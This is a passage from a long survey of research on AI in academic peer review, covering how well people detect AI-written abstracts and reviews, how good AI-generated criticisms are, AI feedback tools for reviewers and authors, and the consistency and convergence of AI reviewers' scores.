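Russell and colleagues make no claim about scientific papers, where detection results are much weaker. In *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026), eight urologists each read 60 abstracts, four for each of 15 published studies. One of the four was the original, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote one each. The urologists recognised 49.3% of the AI abstracts and wrongly flagged 37.6% of the human ones as AI-written.

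The urologists recognised 56.8% of GPT-5.5's abstracts as AI-written but only 40.0% of Claude's, which they called human almost as often as they did the real ones. Their confident judgements were no more accurate than their hesitant ones, and they agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. Hack and colleagues cite a similar study in which 20 otolaryngology clinicians were 44.7% accurate.

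Other tests of academic readers have given similar or slightly better results. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists an experiment in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which peer reviewers in human-computer interaction did no better than chance at judging abstracts. Comparing two texts side by side may be easier. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* (2025), 35 experts judged pairs of essays and were right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and familiarity with the topic made no significant difference.

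Physicists did better with research plans. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) gave four physicists 32 one-page proposals, 24 by models from mid-2025 and eight by researchers. The physicists recognised 79% of the AI proposals and mistook 28% of the human ones for AI. Their overall accuracy was about 77%, but answering "AI" every time would have scored 75%.

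Liu and colleagues also gave the proposals to newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 classified all 32 correctly, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised only 67% of the AI proposals. The physicists and the two best models named much the same clues, such as a tidy five-step plan, round-number timelines and missing citations, but the physicists often disagreed about whether a given feature suggested an AI or a human author.

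| Judges and texts | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: four biomedical researchers, abstracts | 68% | 14% | 54 |
| Russell and colleagues: four non-experts, news and magazine articles | 57% | 52% | 5 |
| Russell and colleagues: average single expert, news and magazine articles | 87% | 6% | 81 |
| *Is it Cake or is it AI?*: 63 lecturers, academic excerpts | 57% | 36% | 21 |
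| Hack and colleagues: eight urologists, abstracts | 49.3% | 37.6% | 11.7 |
| Liu and colleagues: four physicists, proposals | 79% | 28% | 51 |

Better models explain only part of the drop from 54 points in 2023 to about 12 in 2026. In Gao's study, ChatGPT had only a title to work from and had to invent the research, so its abstracts were vague, whereas the models in Hack's study had the paper's text. Abstracts are also short and formulaic whoever writes them, so they offer few clues.

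Longer passages give authors more choices about how to build an argument. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas, 2026) compared the introductions of 76 linguistics papers with versions written by four models. Linguists describe an introduction as a series of moves that establish a topic, point out a gap in earlier research and explain how the paper fills it. The models almost always made all three moves, while people more often left one out. Given a plain instruction, ChatGPT used the same sequence of three smaller steps in 57% of its introductions, compared with 25% for the most common sequence in the human ones.

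A reader who relied almost entirely on this structure was right in 90% of blind judgements. One reader's result shows that the structure contains usable evidence, but not that ordinary reviewers notice it. Rewording the sentences would leave this evidence largely intact.

### Peer reviews

There is little direct evidence on how well people recognise AI-written peer reviews. None of these experiments asked authors, reviewers or area chairs to sort a known mixture of human and AI reviews, so these groups' recall and false positive rate are unknown. The closest substitute is a count of complaints. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) searched 159,775 author comments on ICLR 2026 submissions and found 58 cases in which authors accused a particular review of being AI-generated. Pangram had labelled 50 of these reviews (86%) as fully AI-generated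 and two as fully human-written.

If authors had accused reviews at random, Pangram would have flagged about 12 of the 58. Authors who complain therefore seem to be right much more often than chance, and many of them pointed to strong evidence such as invented references. Baumann and colleagues treat the complaints as independent confirmation of Pangram's labels, but the company published those labels, and some authors may have seen them before complaining.

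The count also doesn't measure how many AI reviews authors fail to recognise. The 50 confirmed complaints cover only 0.3% of the reviews that Pangram labelled as fully AI-generated, but authors may have noticed many others and not complained, since accusing a reviewer in public is risky.

Forcing everyone to guess whether text is AI-written would probably produce many false accusations. If Pangram's labels for ICLR 2026 were correct and authors judged reviews as well as Liu's physicists judged proposals, the authors would correctly flag about 12,600 AI reviews and wrongly flag about 16,800 others. About 57% of their accusations would be false.

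It is unclear whether machine learning researchers would do better than the physicists. Many use language models often, as Russell's experts did, and a full review is longer than an abstract. But the experts' clues included invented quotations and cheerful conclusions, which are rare in reviews. The experiments also mostly compared human texts with fully AI-generated ones, so they are little guide to how people would judge the AI-polished and mixed reviews that conferences now receive.

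*Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) reports that AI reviews are less specific than human reviews and less closely tied to the manuscript, and *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) also lists wordiness and generic phrasing. These differences are averages, so they may not help much in identifying a single AI review. At ICLR 2026, fully AI-generated reviews averaged 507 words and the others averaged 424, but most reviews in both groups were between 261 and 672 words long.

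Stock requests have the same weakness. When Baumann and colleagues had Claude review 60 papers with one fixed instruction, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in its reviews of 21.7% of them. In a sample of real ICLR reviews that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated, the most common phrase appeared in only 0.8%, probably because reviewers use many models and instructions. An author who receives three or four reviews also cannot tell that a question recurs across hundreds of papers.

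### Why the clues change

Russell's experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25% and originality in 24%. They looked for words such as "crucial" and "testament", examples in groups of three, and quotations in which every speaker sounded the same. Non-experts suspected any unusual word or neutral tone. They also expected people to write more grammatically than models, while the experts took flawless grammar as a sign of AI.

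A clue can stop working when the model changes. One expert who relied heavily on vocabulary, and had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch after flagging none in the first batch. The expert who missed the o1-pro articles had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, but o1-pro used both. These experts also associated dashes with human writing, but by the time Interaksyon published *Too many em dashes?*, readers commonly took them as a sign of ChatGPT.

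People's writing habits also change. Some human-written articles contained "delve" or "crucial", and experts mentioned vocabulary in 31% of their explanations for wrongly flagging human work as AI-generated. This error will become more common if writers pick up more phrases from the AI text they read. Other writers will avoid those words for fear of being accused of using AI, and anyone who wants to hide AI use can tell a model to avoid them.

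A written list of clues is also a poor substitute for the skill. Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o their experts' guidebook of clues and asked it to explain its reasoning. The model caught 78% of the AI articles but only 3% of the disguised ones, and it wrongly flagged 11% of the human articles.

### Style and truth

Suspecting that AI wrote a text can distort how people judge its content. Hack and colleagues describe an essay contest at the journal *Stroke* in which reviewers correctly identified whether a human or an AI had written an essay exactly half the time, yet were strongly biased against essays they suspected were AI-written. Reviewers who act on such guesses penalise both human and AI essays, whether or not the claims are sound.

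Recognising AI text correctly doesn't show whether it is accurate either. *TADDLE* (2026), which presents a tool for finding deficient AI reviews, notes that an accurate AI review and a wholly invented one can have the same style. Every result in the ChatGPT abstracts that Gao and colleagues tested was made up, although the patient numbers were plausible for each disease. Hack's models, by contrast, summarised real studies and were told to use only the data in the paper. A reader who correctly labelled both sets "AI" still wouldn't have known which abstracts described real studies.

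## How good are reviews written by AI?

A review has no answer key, so researchers usually measure its quality by asking people to rate it. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested at NeurIPS 2022 whether such ratings can be trusted. They lengthened ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding information, for instance by repeating the summary in other sections and copying in the paper's abstract. Each of 458 reviewers and area chairs then rated either the original or the padded version of one review, chosen at random. The padded versions scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale, and they also received higher marks for understanding the paper.

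This length bias matters for comparisons with AI because AI reviews tend to be longer, though the difference is usually much smaller than in the experiment. Authors were also biased against reviews that recommended rejecting their own paper. They rated these reviews 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended accepting it, even after Goldberg and colleagues adjusted for length and quality. People who rated the same review disagreed about as much as reviewers of the same paper do.

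Comparing a model's verdict with the human one avoids these ratings but is no more reliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A model could therefore disagree with a human decision and still be right. It could also reach the same decision for the wrong reasons.

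### Judging one criticism at a time

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge each criticism in a review separately. (A different group ran the ICML trial, whose first author is also called Kim.) The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, in the physical, biological and health sciences. The human criticisms came from the journals' official reviews. The AI criticisms came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, the leading models of late 2025. Each model could open the paper's supplementary files and code, and could search the web except for the publisher's site.

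The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed and the reviewer had described it clearly. They rated the significance of correct criticisms as 0, 1 or 2. If a criticism scored at least 1, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A criticism passed on all counts if it was correct, scored 2 and had enough evidence. For each paper, the scientists also picked the best and worst human reviews.

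| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passed on all counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

About 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong, compared with 8% of the best human reviewer's, but the model's correct criticisms were more significant. Its overall pass rate was also higher, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. The other two models did about as well as the best human reviewer, and all three did clearly better than the worst.

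Some of this advantage comes from the rules of the comparison. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained almost nine on average. Kim and colleagues consider this limit a stricter bar for AI, but it also made the models leave out their weaker points. People who list every typo lower their own pass rate. In total, the scientists gave 544 full passes to the best human reviewers and 259 to GPT-5.2, so authors got about twice as many useful points from the best human review. The models were also told to support every claim with quotations, which probably raised their evidence scores.

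When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the best human review in 48.6% of cases, and at least as good as the worst in 73.4%. The other two models' reviews were at least as good as the best human review in just over 30% of cases. A good human reviewer was therefore still more likely than not to write a better review than the best model, but authors don't always get one.

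The scientists' judgements of correctness are less reliable than the percentages suggest. When two of them rated the same 908 criticisms, they agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but because most criticisms are correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Kim and colleagues prefer a measure that is less sensitive to this imbalance, and by that measure agreement was almost perfect. The scientists agreed that most criticisms were correct, but they often disagreed about which ones were not. Journals eventually published all 82 papers, so the study can't show whether a model would recognise a paper that journals should reject.

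Because such a study is expensive to repeat, Kim and colleagues built a benchmark, PeerReview Bench, in which an AI model replaces the scientists as judge. The AI judge gives GPT-5.2 a pass rate of 88.9%, while the scientists gave it 60.0%. For Gemini 3.0 Pro the two rates are close, at 53.4% and 50.2%. The benchmark uses slightly fewer papers, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap for one model. The AI judge seems more lenient than the scientists, at least towards GPT-5.2, so the 93.8% it gives the newer GPT-5.4 is weak evidence that AI reviews have improved. The benchmark also measures what share of the best human criticisms a model raises itself. With five criticisms per paper, no model raised more than 39%.

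### Typical mistakes

The scientists also commented on the AI reviews in their own words. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 of these comments into types of weakness and 132 into types of strength.

The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that a model did not know what is normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper from the laboratory CERN for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that CERN keeps this information internally and does not expect authors to publish it. Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

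In 37 comments, scientists pointed out that a model had wrongly reported something as missing from the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air quality in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction in eight lines and gave an equation for it. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to models losing track of material when they read many long files.

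The models did best at checks that take people a long time. Scientists most often praised the models' attention to statistics and methods (45 comments) and their reading of the researchers' code (28). GPT-5.2 noticed that one paper's main equation, written algorithm and code left it unclear which version of the method the researchers had used. The expert was impressed and admitted that they don't usually read code because it takes too much time.

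This evidence suggests that human reviewers more often fail by leaving things out. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. People also make false criticisms. The worst human reviewers were wrong about a fifth of the time, at least as often as the models.

### Technical errors and the AAAI 2026 pilot

Technical checking was also AI's main strength at the AAAI 2026 conference, where every paper in full review received a clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which used GPT-5, according to Verma. The system examined each paper in five stages, looking for problems in the story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could search for related work and run code to check calculations. It then drafted a review,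 checked the draft against the paper and revised it. Reviewing the whole conference took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, 2,009 of them about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points they had not considered. But they rated AI reviews 0.38 points worse for overemphasising minor issues and 0.22 worse for containing technical errors. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation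 of the paper.

Both biases that Goldberg and colleagues found could have helped the AI reviews here. Respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long, but length can still raise ratings. The AI reviews never recommended rejection, so authors had less reason to resent them. AI's advantage was indeed larger among authors than among committee members. Respondents also knew which reviews were AI-written, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

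To test the system without relying on opinions, Biswas and colleagues had a model plant errors in papers from the previous year's conference, one error at a time. They then had a model judge whether each review identified the planted error. They compared the full system with a single instruction to review the paper:

| Type of planted error | Caught with a single instruction | Caught by the full system |
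|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Story | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.7% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All 783 errors | 42.9% | 63.9% |

A reviewer who uploads a paper to a chatbot and asks for a review is using something closer to the single instruction, so the pilot's results probably overstate the quality of the AI reviews that reviewers produce on their own. The test also counts only the errors that the system caught, not its false alarms, so a system that complained about everything would score well. Errors planted by a model may also be easier for another model to find than the mistakes researchers make.

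### Criticism drawn from the appendix

The newest models look for problems in parts of a paper that human reviewers often skip. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) had two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) review 800 recent conference papers with appendices of at least 15 pages. They gave the models a short instruction, like one a busy reviewer might type, and then had each model name the section each weakness came from.

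In AI reviews of the ICLR 2027 papers, 62.0% of the weaknesses drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024. For the older GPT-5, the figure was below 30%, so frequent use of the appendix is mainly a feature of newer models.

The newer models also use the main text. Of the weaknesses they identified, 62.0% drew on the appendix, but only 14.2% rested on the appendix alone, while the other 47.8% drew on both. For instance, one AI review pointed out that an equation in the main text multiplied a term by a variable, while two appendices gave the multiplier as 1.0.

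Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models give every line equal weight, while people treat the main text as the paper and the appendix as support. The figures fit this explanation, because in a paper with 9 pages of main text and 15 of appendix, the appendix makes up 62.5% of the pages.

Only 1.4% of the AI criticisms of the appendix and 1.7% of the human ones concerned a paper's core idea, so the study's figures don't support its claim that AI criticisms differ from human ones in rarely doing so. A much clearer difference is that 32.2% of the human criticisms were about presentation, such as authors moving essential explanations to the appendix, compared with 2.1% of the AI ones. More than half of the AI criticisms were about methodology.

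This attention to the appendix helps only if the criticisms are right, which Ghosh and colleagues did not measure. A model may be the only reviewer to look for errors there, since ICLR does not require reviewers to read appendices. But a long list of minor faults can make a good paper look weak to a reviewer or area chair who does not sort them by importance.

AI-written criticisms have apparently reached official reviews. In samples of 200 ICLR reviews per year, the share of weaknesses involving the appendix rose from 6.1% in 2024 to 11.3% in 2025 and 27.6% in 2026. If 8.4% of human criticisms and 62.0% of model criticisms still involve the appendix, models would have to have written about 36% of the weaknesses in the 2026 sample. This is a rough estimate, and the timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the increase.

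### Novelty and importance

The evidence is much less favourable on whether AI can judge a paper's novelty or importance. In written comments on the AAAI pilot, the most frequent complaint was that AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. The system also missed planted errors in significance more often than any other type.

This is compatible with the high significance ratings that AI criticisms received in the study of *Nature*-family papers. The scientists in that study rated how much a paper would improve if its authors dealt with the criticism, not whether the model could tell an important paper from a trivial one. A missing control experiment can be a significant criticism even if the paper's question isn't worth asking.

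AI-assisted reviews at machine learning conferences also contain a smaller share of comments on originality, and a larger share of summary, than other reviews do. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, which covers 188,198 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews, the latest from ICLR 2025. They used a classifier to label sentences by topic, such as summary, originality, soundness or clarity, and compared reviews that showed signs of AI assistance with those that didn't.

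This doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because reviewers who know little about a topic may both avoid judging originality and be more likely to use AI. Wu and colleagues identified AI-assisted reviews with the mixture method, which its developers had validated only on collections of text. Some reviews are therefore probably in the wrong group, but random mistakes would make the measured difference too small.

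A management journal, *Organization Science*, has reported a similar narrowing. Its AI task force published its findings in an editorial, *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). AI-generated writing in the journal's reviews is of lower quality and covers a less diverse set of topics than human writing, according to a seminar abstract (HKUST, *More Versus Better*, 2026). More than 30% of the reviews show some AI involvement, according to the task force's *More Versus Better, Part III* (Organization Science). The findings suggest that the problem is not specific to machine learning. But the comparison is between reviewers who chose to use AI and those who didn't, and badly written reviews can still contain good judgements.

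Models can also be far too generous when deciding whether to accept a paper. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference on language processing. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini accepted nearly all of them, so their decisions were no help in choosing between papers. o3 and GPT-5 accepted almost two thirds, while the conference accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. This comparison is fair only if the 137 manuscripts were typical submissions. Also, nobody told the models how selective to be.

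Most of this evidence comes from GPT-5 or older models, and newer ones may judge novelty better. The only hint about the 2026 models comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who found that these models almost never criticised a paper's opening pages, where authors explain why their problem matters. Human reviewers often raise objections there.

### Feedback for reviewers

An AI system can also help a human reviewer write a clearer review without judging the paper itself. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested this on 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025 in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* They randomly selected about half of the reviews for feedback from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

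The system looked in each review for vague criticisms, unprofessional remarks and questions that the paper already answered, but didn't suggest new criticisms. Two copies of the model each drafted comments on the review. Other copies merged the drafts, removed inaccurate or trivial comments and formatted the result. If the comments passed a set of automatic checks, the reviewer received them about an hour after submitting the review and was free to ignore them. Authors and area chairs never saw the comments.

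One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?", referring to a family of language models. The system replied that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2 and asked what else the reviewer wanted to know. The reviewer then changed the question to one about Llama 3 on a particular dataset, which the authors could answer.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison is slightly unfair because the system gave no feedback on reviews that were selected for it but already well written. Reviewers revised at least 22.4% of all 22,467 selected reviews, so feedback raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points. They adopted about 12,000 suggestions, or 18% of those they received.

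Thakkar and colleagues had two AI researchers compare 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which. The researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All these reviews came from people who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result applies to reviewers who followed most of the feedback, not to the average reviewer. Reviews revised after feedback also grew by an average of 80 words, and the NeurIPS padding experiment suggests that length alone may explain part of the preference.

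Feedback also made the later discussion slightly longer, increasing the length of authors' replies by 6% and reviewers' answers by 5.5%. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the others, a difference that chance could explain. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can get reviewers to clarify their comments, but not that it leads to better decisions.

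In 2026, ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for several language processing conferences, also tried a tool that flags problems in reviews. *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* warns against assuming that a flagged review is bad or that an unflagged one is good. In its 2026 trial of AI-assisted reviewing, NeurIPS planned to have area chairs assess reviews without knowing whether the reviewer had AI help. This should keep prejudice for or against AI from affecting the ratings, but it won't remove the preference for longer reviews.

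### Feedback for authors

The private feedback that ICLR offered authors before submission came from Google's Paper Assistant Tool. Google has upgraded the tool's underlying models between conferences, so results from one conference may not apply to the version at the next. The evidence for the tool consists of surveys of authors who used it at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, and at ICML. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) gives these results:

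| Authors' answers | STOC (124 authors) | ICML (733 authors) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| It made the paper clearer or more readable | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Its feedback was mostly or entirely grounded | 55.8% | 64.8% |

One in ten of the STOC authors said the tool had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. At ICML, 35.4% of respondents whose papers had theoretical results said the same, according to ICLR, and 31% of those with experimental results said the feedback led them to run new experiments.

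These are the authors' own reports. Nobody checked the errors independently or compared the papers with similar ones whose authors had not used the tool. Authors who found it useful may also have been more likely to answer the survey. A new experiment doesn't necessarily improve a paper, since some authors may have run one only because they expected a reviewer to ask for it.

The surveys also show that authors can value feedback that is often wrong. More than a third of the ICML authors, and over 40% of those at STOC, did not consider the feedback mostly grounded, yet nearly all of them would use the tool again. Authors know their own papers well enough to dismiss mistaken criticisms quickly, and catching one real error before submission can make up for many false alarms. An area chair given the same feedback would have to check each point in a less familiar paper, and could hold an unnoticed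 false alarm against the authors.

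## Are AI reviewers independent, consistent and impartial?

A conference asks several people to review a paper because each may notice something the others miss. Suppose a paper has a serious flaw that any one reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing. If three reviewers work independently, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one notices it. If they always notice the same flaws, the chance stays at 50%, and the second and third reviews add nothing, even if each is good on its own.

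### Critique overlap at ICLR

Gusev measured how often reviewers of the same paper repeat each other. If review A raises a set of problems G_A and review B a set G_B, their critique overlap is

|G_A ∩ G_B| / min(|G_A|, |G_B|),

which is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the review that raises fewer. If one review raises four problems, another raises ten, and two are the same, the overlap is 2/4, or 50%. A short review that only repeats points from a longer one has an overlap of 100%.

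A language model, GPT-6 Luna, listed the problems that each review raised and then grouped those that the authors could address with a single fix. For example, two reviewers who both object that a paper tests only small models raise one problem, while two who each name a different missing comparison raise two problems.

The average overlap at ICLR rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Each reviewer raised about the same number of problems in both years (7.2 and 7.3), but three reviews of a paper together contained 19.0 distinct problems in 2027, down from 19.9. A third review added 5.46 problems that the other two had not raised, or about 75% of its total, compared with 6.12, or 85%, a year earlier. Overlap also rose in the latest available year at ICML, from 8.4% to 11.6%, and at NeurIPS, from 8.0% to 9.1%.

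Gusev then compared pairs of reviews according to whether the MELD detector had flagged them:

| Pair of ICLR reviews | Share of pairs, 2026 | Overlap, 2026 | Share of pairs, 2027 | Overlap, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither flagged | 32.1% | 10.8% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| One flagged | 46.6% | 11.9% | 44.6% | 17.9% |
| Both flagged | 21.3% | 14.1% | 40.4% | 27.5% |

The 13-point difference between the top and bottom rows in 2027 exaggerates the role of AI, because papers that receive flagged reviews may have more obvious faults. Gusev therefore also compared reviews of the same paper, using papers with at least two flagged and two unflagged reviews. Flagged pairs overlapped more than unflagged pairs by 3.0 points in 2024–2025 and 4.5 points in 2026–2027. In five groups of journals, the difference was 5.4 points.

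#### Alternative explanations

The model that matches reviews might find more overlap between two of them just because they share an AI style. To test this, Gusev had GPT-6 Luna reword two human reviews of each of 600 older ICLR papers while keeping their content. Polishing raised the overlap by 0.5 points and rewriting from an outline raised it by 0.9, so style can explain only part of the difference.

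MELD might also tend to flag reviewers who make common criticisms, whether or not they use AI. Gusev checked this on ICLR reviews from 2020 to 2023, before reviewers had ChatGPT, by treating the 45% with the highest MELD scores as flagged. Pairs of flagged reviews overlapped 3.3 points less than other pairs in 2020, and only 0.2 points more in 2023. A second detector, GigaCheck, gave a within-paper difference of 5.4 points for 2026–2027, close to MELD's.

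Flagged reviews don't account for the whole rise, since overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, by 3.7 points. Gusev speculates that some reviewers reword a chatbot's criticisms, which no text detector can identify. A change to the review form may also have contributed. ICLR asked for "weaknesses" in 2026 and "critical weaknesses" in 2027, and reviewers who concentrate on the most serious problems may well pick the same ones. Gusev tested the effect of an earlier change to the form, but not of this one. However, the number of problems per review stayed steady, which suggests that reviewers didn't become much more selective.

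The measurement depends on AI. Repeating the whole analysis on a sample with three other models also showed a rise, of 7.9 to 9.6 points, but no person has checked whether the models group problems correctly. GPT-6 Luna also missed more matches in papers without flagged reviews, which distorts comparisons between papers, though apparently not within them. AI also wrote the study's code and text, which is no reason to reject the results. Gusev has published the code, the reviews and the extracted problems so that others can check for mistakes. Until someone does, the within-paper difference is the safest finding, and the exact size of the rise is less certain.

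### Panels of AI reviewers

Two reviews written entirely by AI seem to overlap much more than two human ones. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. The gap depends on what counts as a match, since Gusev quotes 25.8% for human reviewers from the same study. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Reviewers Converge?*, also found AI-generated reviews more alike than human ones, according to Gusev.

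An AI reviewer's criticisms overlap far less with a human reviewer's than with another AI reviewer's. In the *Nature* study, replacing one person on a panel with one AI reviewer therefore left the variety of criticisms almost unchanged. The criticisms become less varied when several members of a panel use AI, and reviewers who write their reviews separately cannot know whether the others are using it.

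Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 conference submissions. The panel of eight agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones.

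The eight AI reviews together also left out 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found, but human reviewers miss most of each other's points too. Gusev found that only about 15% of a third ICLR review in 2026 repeated anything in the other two. The comparison is rough because the two studies match criticisms differently, but it suggests that a large AI panel covers much of what people find.

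In another part of the study, nine AI systems decided whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human ones. But the conference had based its decisions on those same human reviews, so the comparison favored the human reviews.

Baumann and colleagues call the similarity of AI reviews a "hivemind effect". In their experiment on 60 papers, AI reviewers' scores correlated 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. They also compared whole reviews by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For reviews of the same paper, similarity averaged 0.882 among AI reviews and 0.811 among human ones, where 1 means identical. However, this measure mixes wording with content. A similar measure that Gusev applied to ICLR hardly changed between 2026 and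 2027, when critique overlap rose most.

Convergence could also reinforce itself if developers train AI reviewers on AI-written reviews. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that such training narrowed the range of ratings and made the reviews more alike. The experiment covered two rounds of training within one model family and did not show that the less varied reviews were worse.

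### Repeating the same score

In *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026), Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested whether models give a paper the same score each time they review it. According to Voss's *56.5% Score Drift* (2026), they had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%.

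Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test, because a model that gave each paper its usual score 94.4% of the time, in independent runs, would pass for only about 56% of papers. All ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model. Voss considers even a one-point change between runs a basic failure, but most human panels also fail by that standard. Some models vary more. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), the standard deviation of repeated scores was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

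A paper's score depends much more on which model reviews it than on random variation between runs. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 papers. The most generous gave an average score of 8.43 and rated 99% of the papers at least a weak accept. The strictest, Anthropic's Haiku, gave an average of 3.95 and rated only 7% that highly. Two reviews of a paper by the same language model typically differed by less than a point.

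### Changes between model versions

A new version of the same model can also change the verdict. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, tested twenty models on ICLR 2027 submissions before the conference had made its decisions, so the models could not have learned the outcomes. Guo counted how often each model gave a 3 or 4 on ICLR's four-level scale, the ratings that favour acceptance:

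| Models compared on randomly drawn submissions | Earlier version | Later version | Papers that moved up | Papers that moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 (183 papers) | 62% | 10% | 0 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (60 papers) | 68% | 15% | 0 | 32 |

Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 23.6% of their initial ICLR 2027 reviews. By that standard, the earlier versions were far too generous and the later ones somewhat too strict. The two Opus versions were only seven months apart. OpenAI's models changed less and were strict in every generation.

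Telling the models how many papers ICLR accepts didn't help. When Guo told them to give a 3 or 4 to roughly the top 30%, Opus 4.6 gave those ratings to 92% of papers in a smaller sample, and Opus 5.5 to 12%.

To find out where the change came from, Guo removed the scores from each Opus version's reviews and had both versions rate the remaining criticisms. Replacing the older version's criticisms with the newer version's lowered the share of favourable ratings by 35 percentage points. The drop was the same when an OpenAI model rated the criticisms, and it was still 24 points after Guo had a model rewrite them in neutral language. The rewritten reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper for the newer version, Opus 5.5, and 12 for the older one, Opus 4.6. A model that lists more weaknesses can therefore make a conference look stricter, even if the additional ones are correct and minor.

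The models' rankings of papers changed much less. On 57 papers, the two Opus versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73, although their shares of favourable ratings differed by 44 percentage points. If each version had accepted the 30% of papers it ranked highest, they would have agreed on about 83% of decisions. Using their actual ratings, they agreed on 57%, which was no better than chance. A conference using AI scores would do better to compare papers rated by the same version than to keep a fixed passing score when the model changes.

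### Comparison with human reviewers

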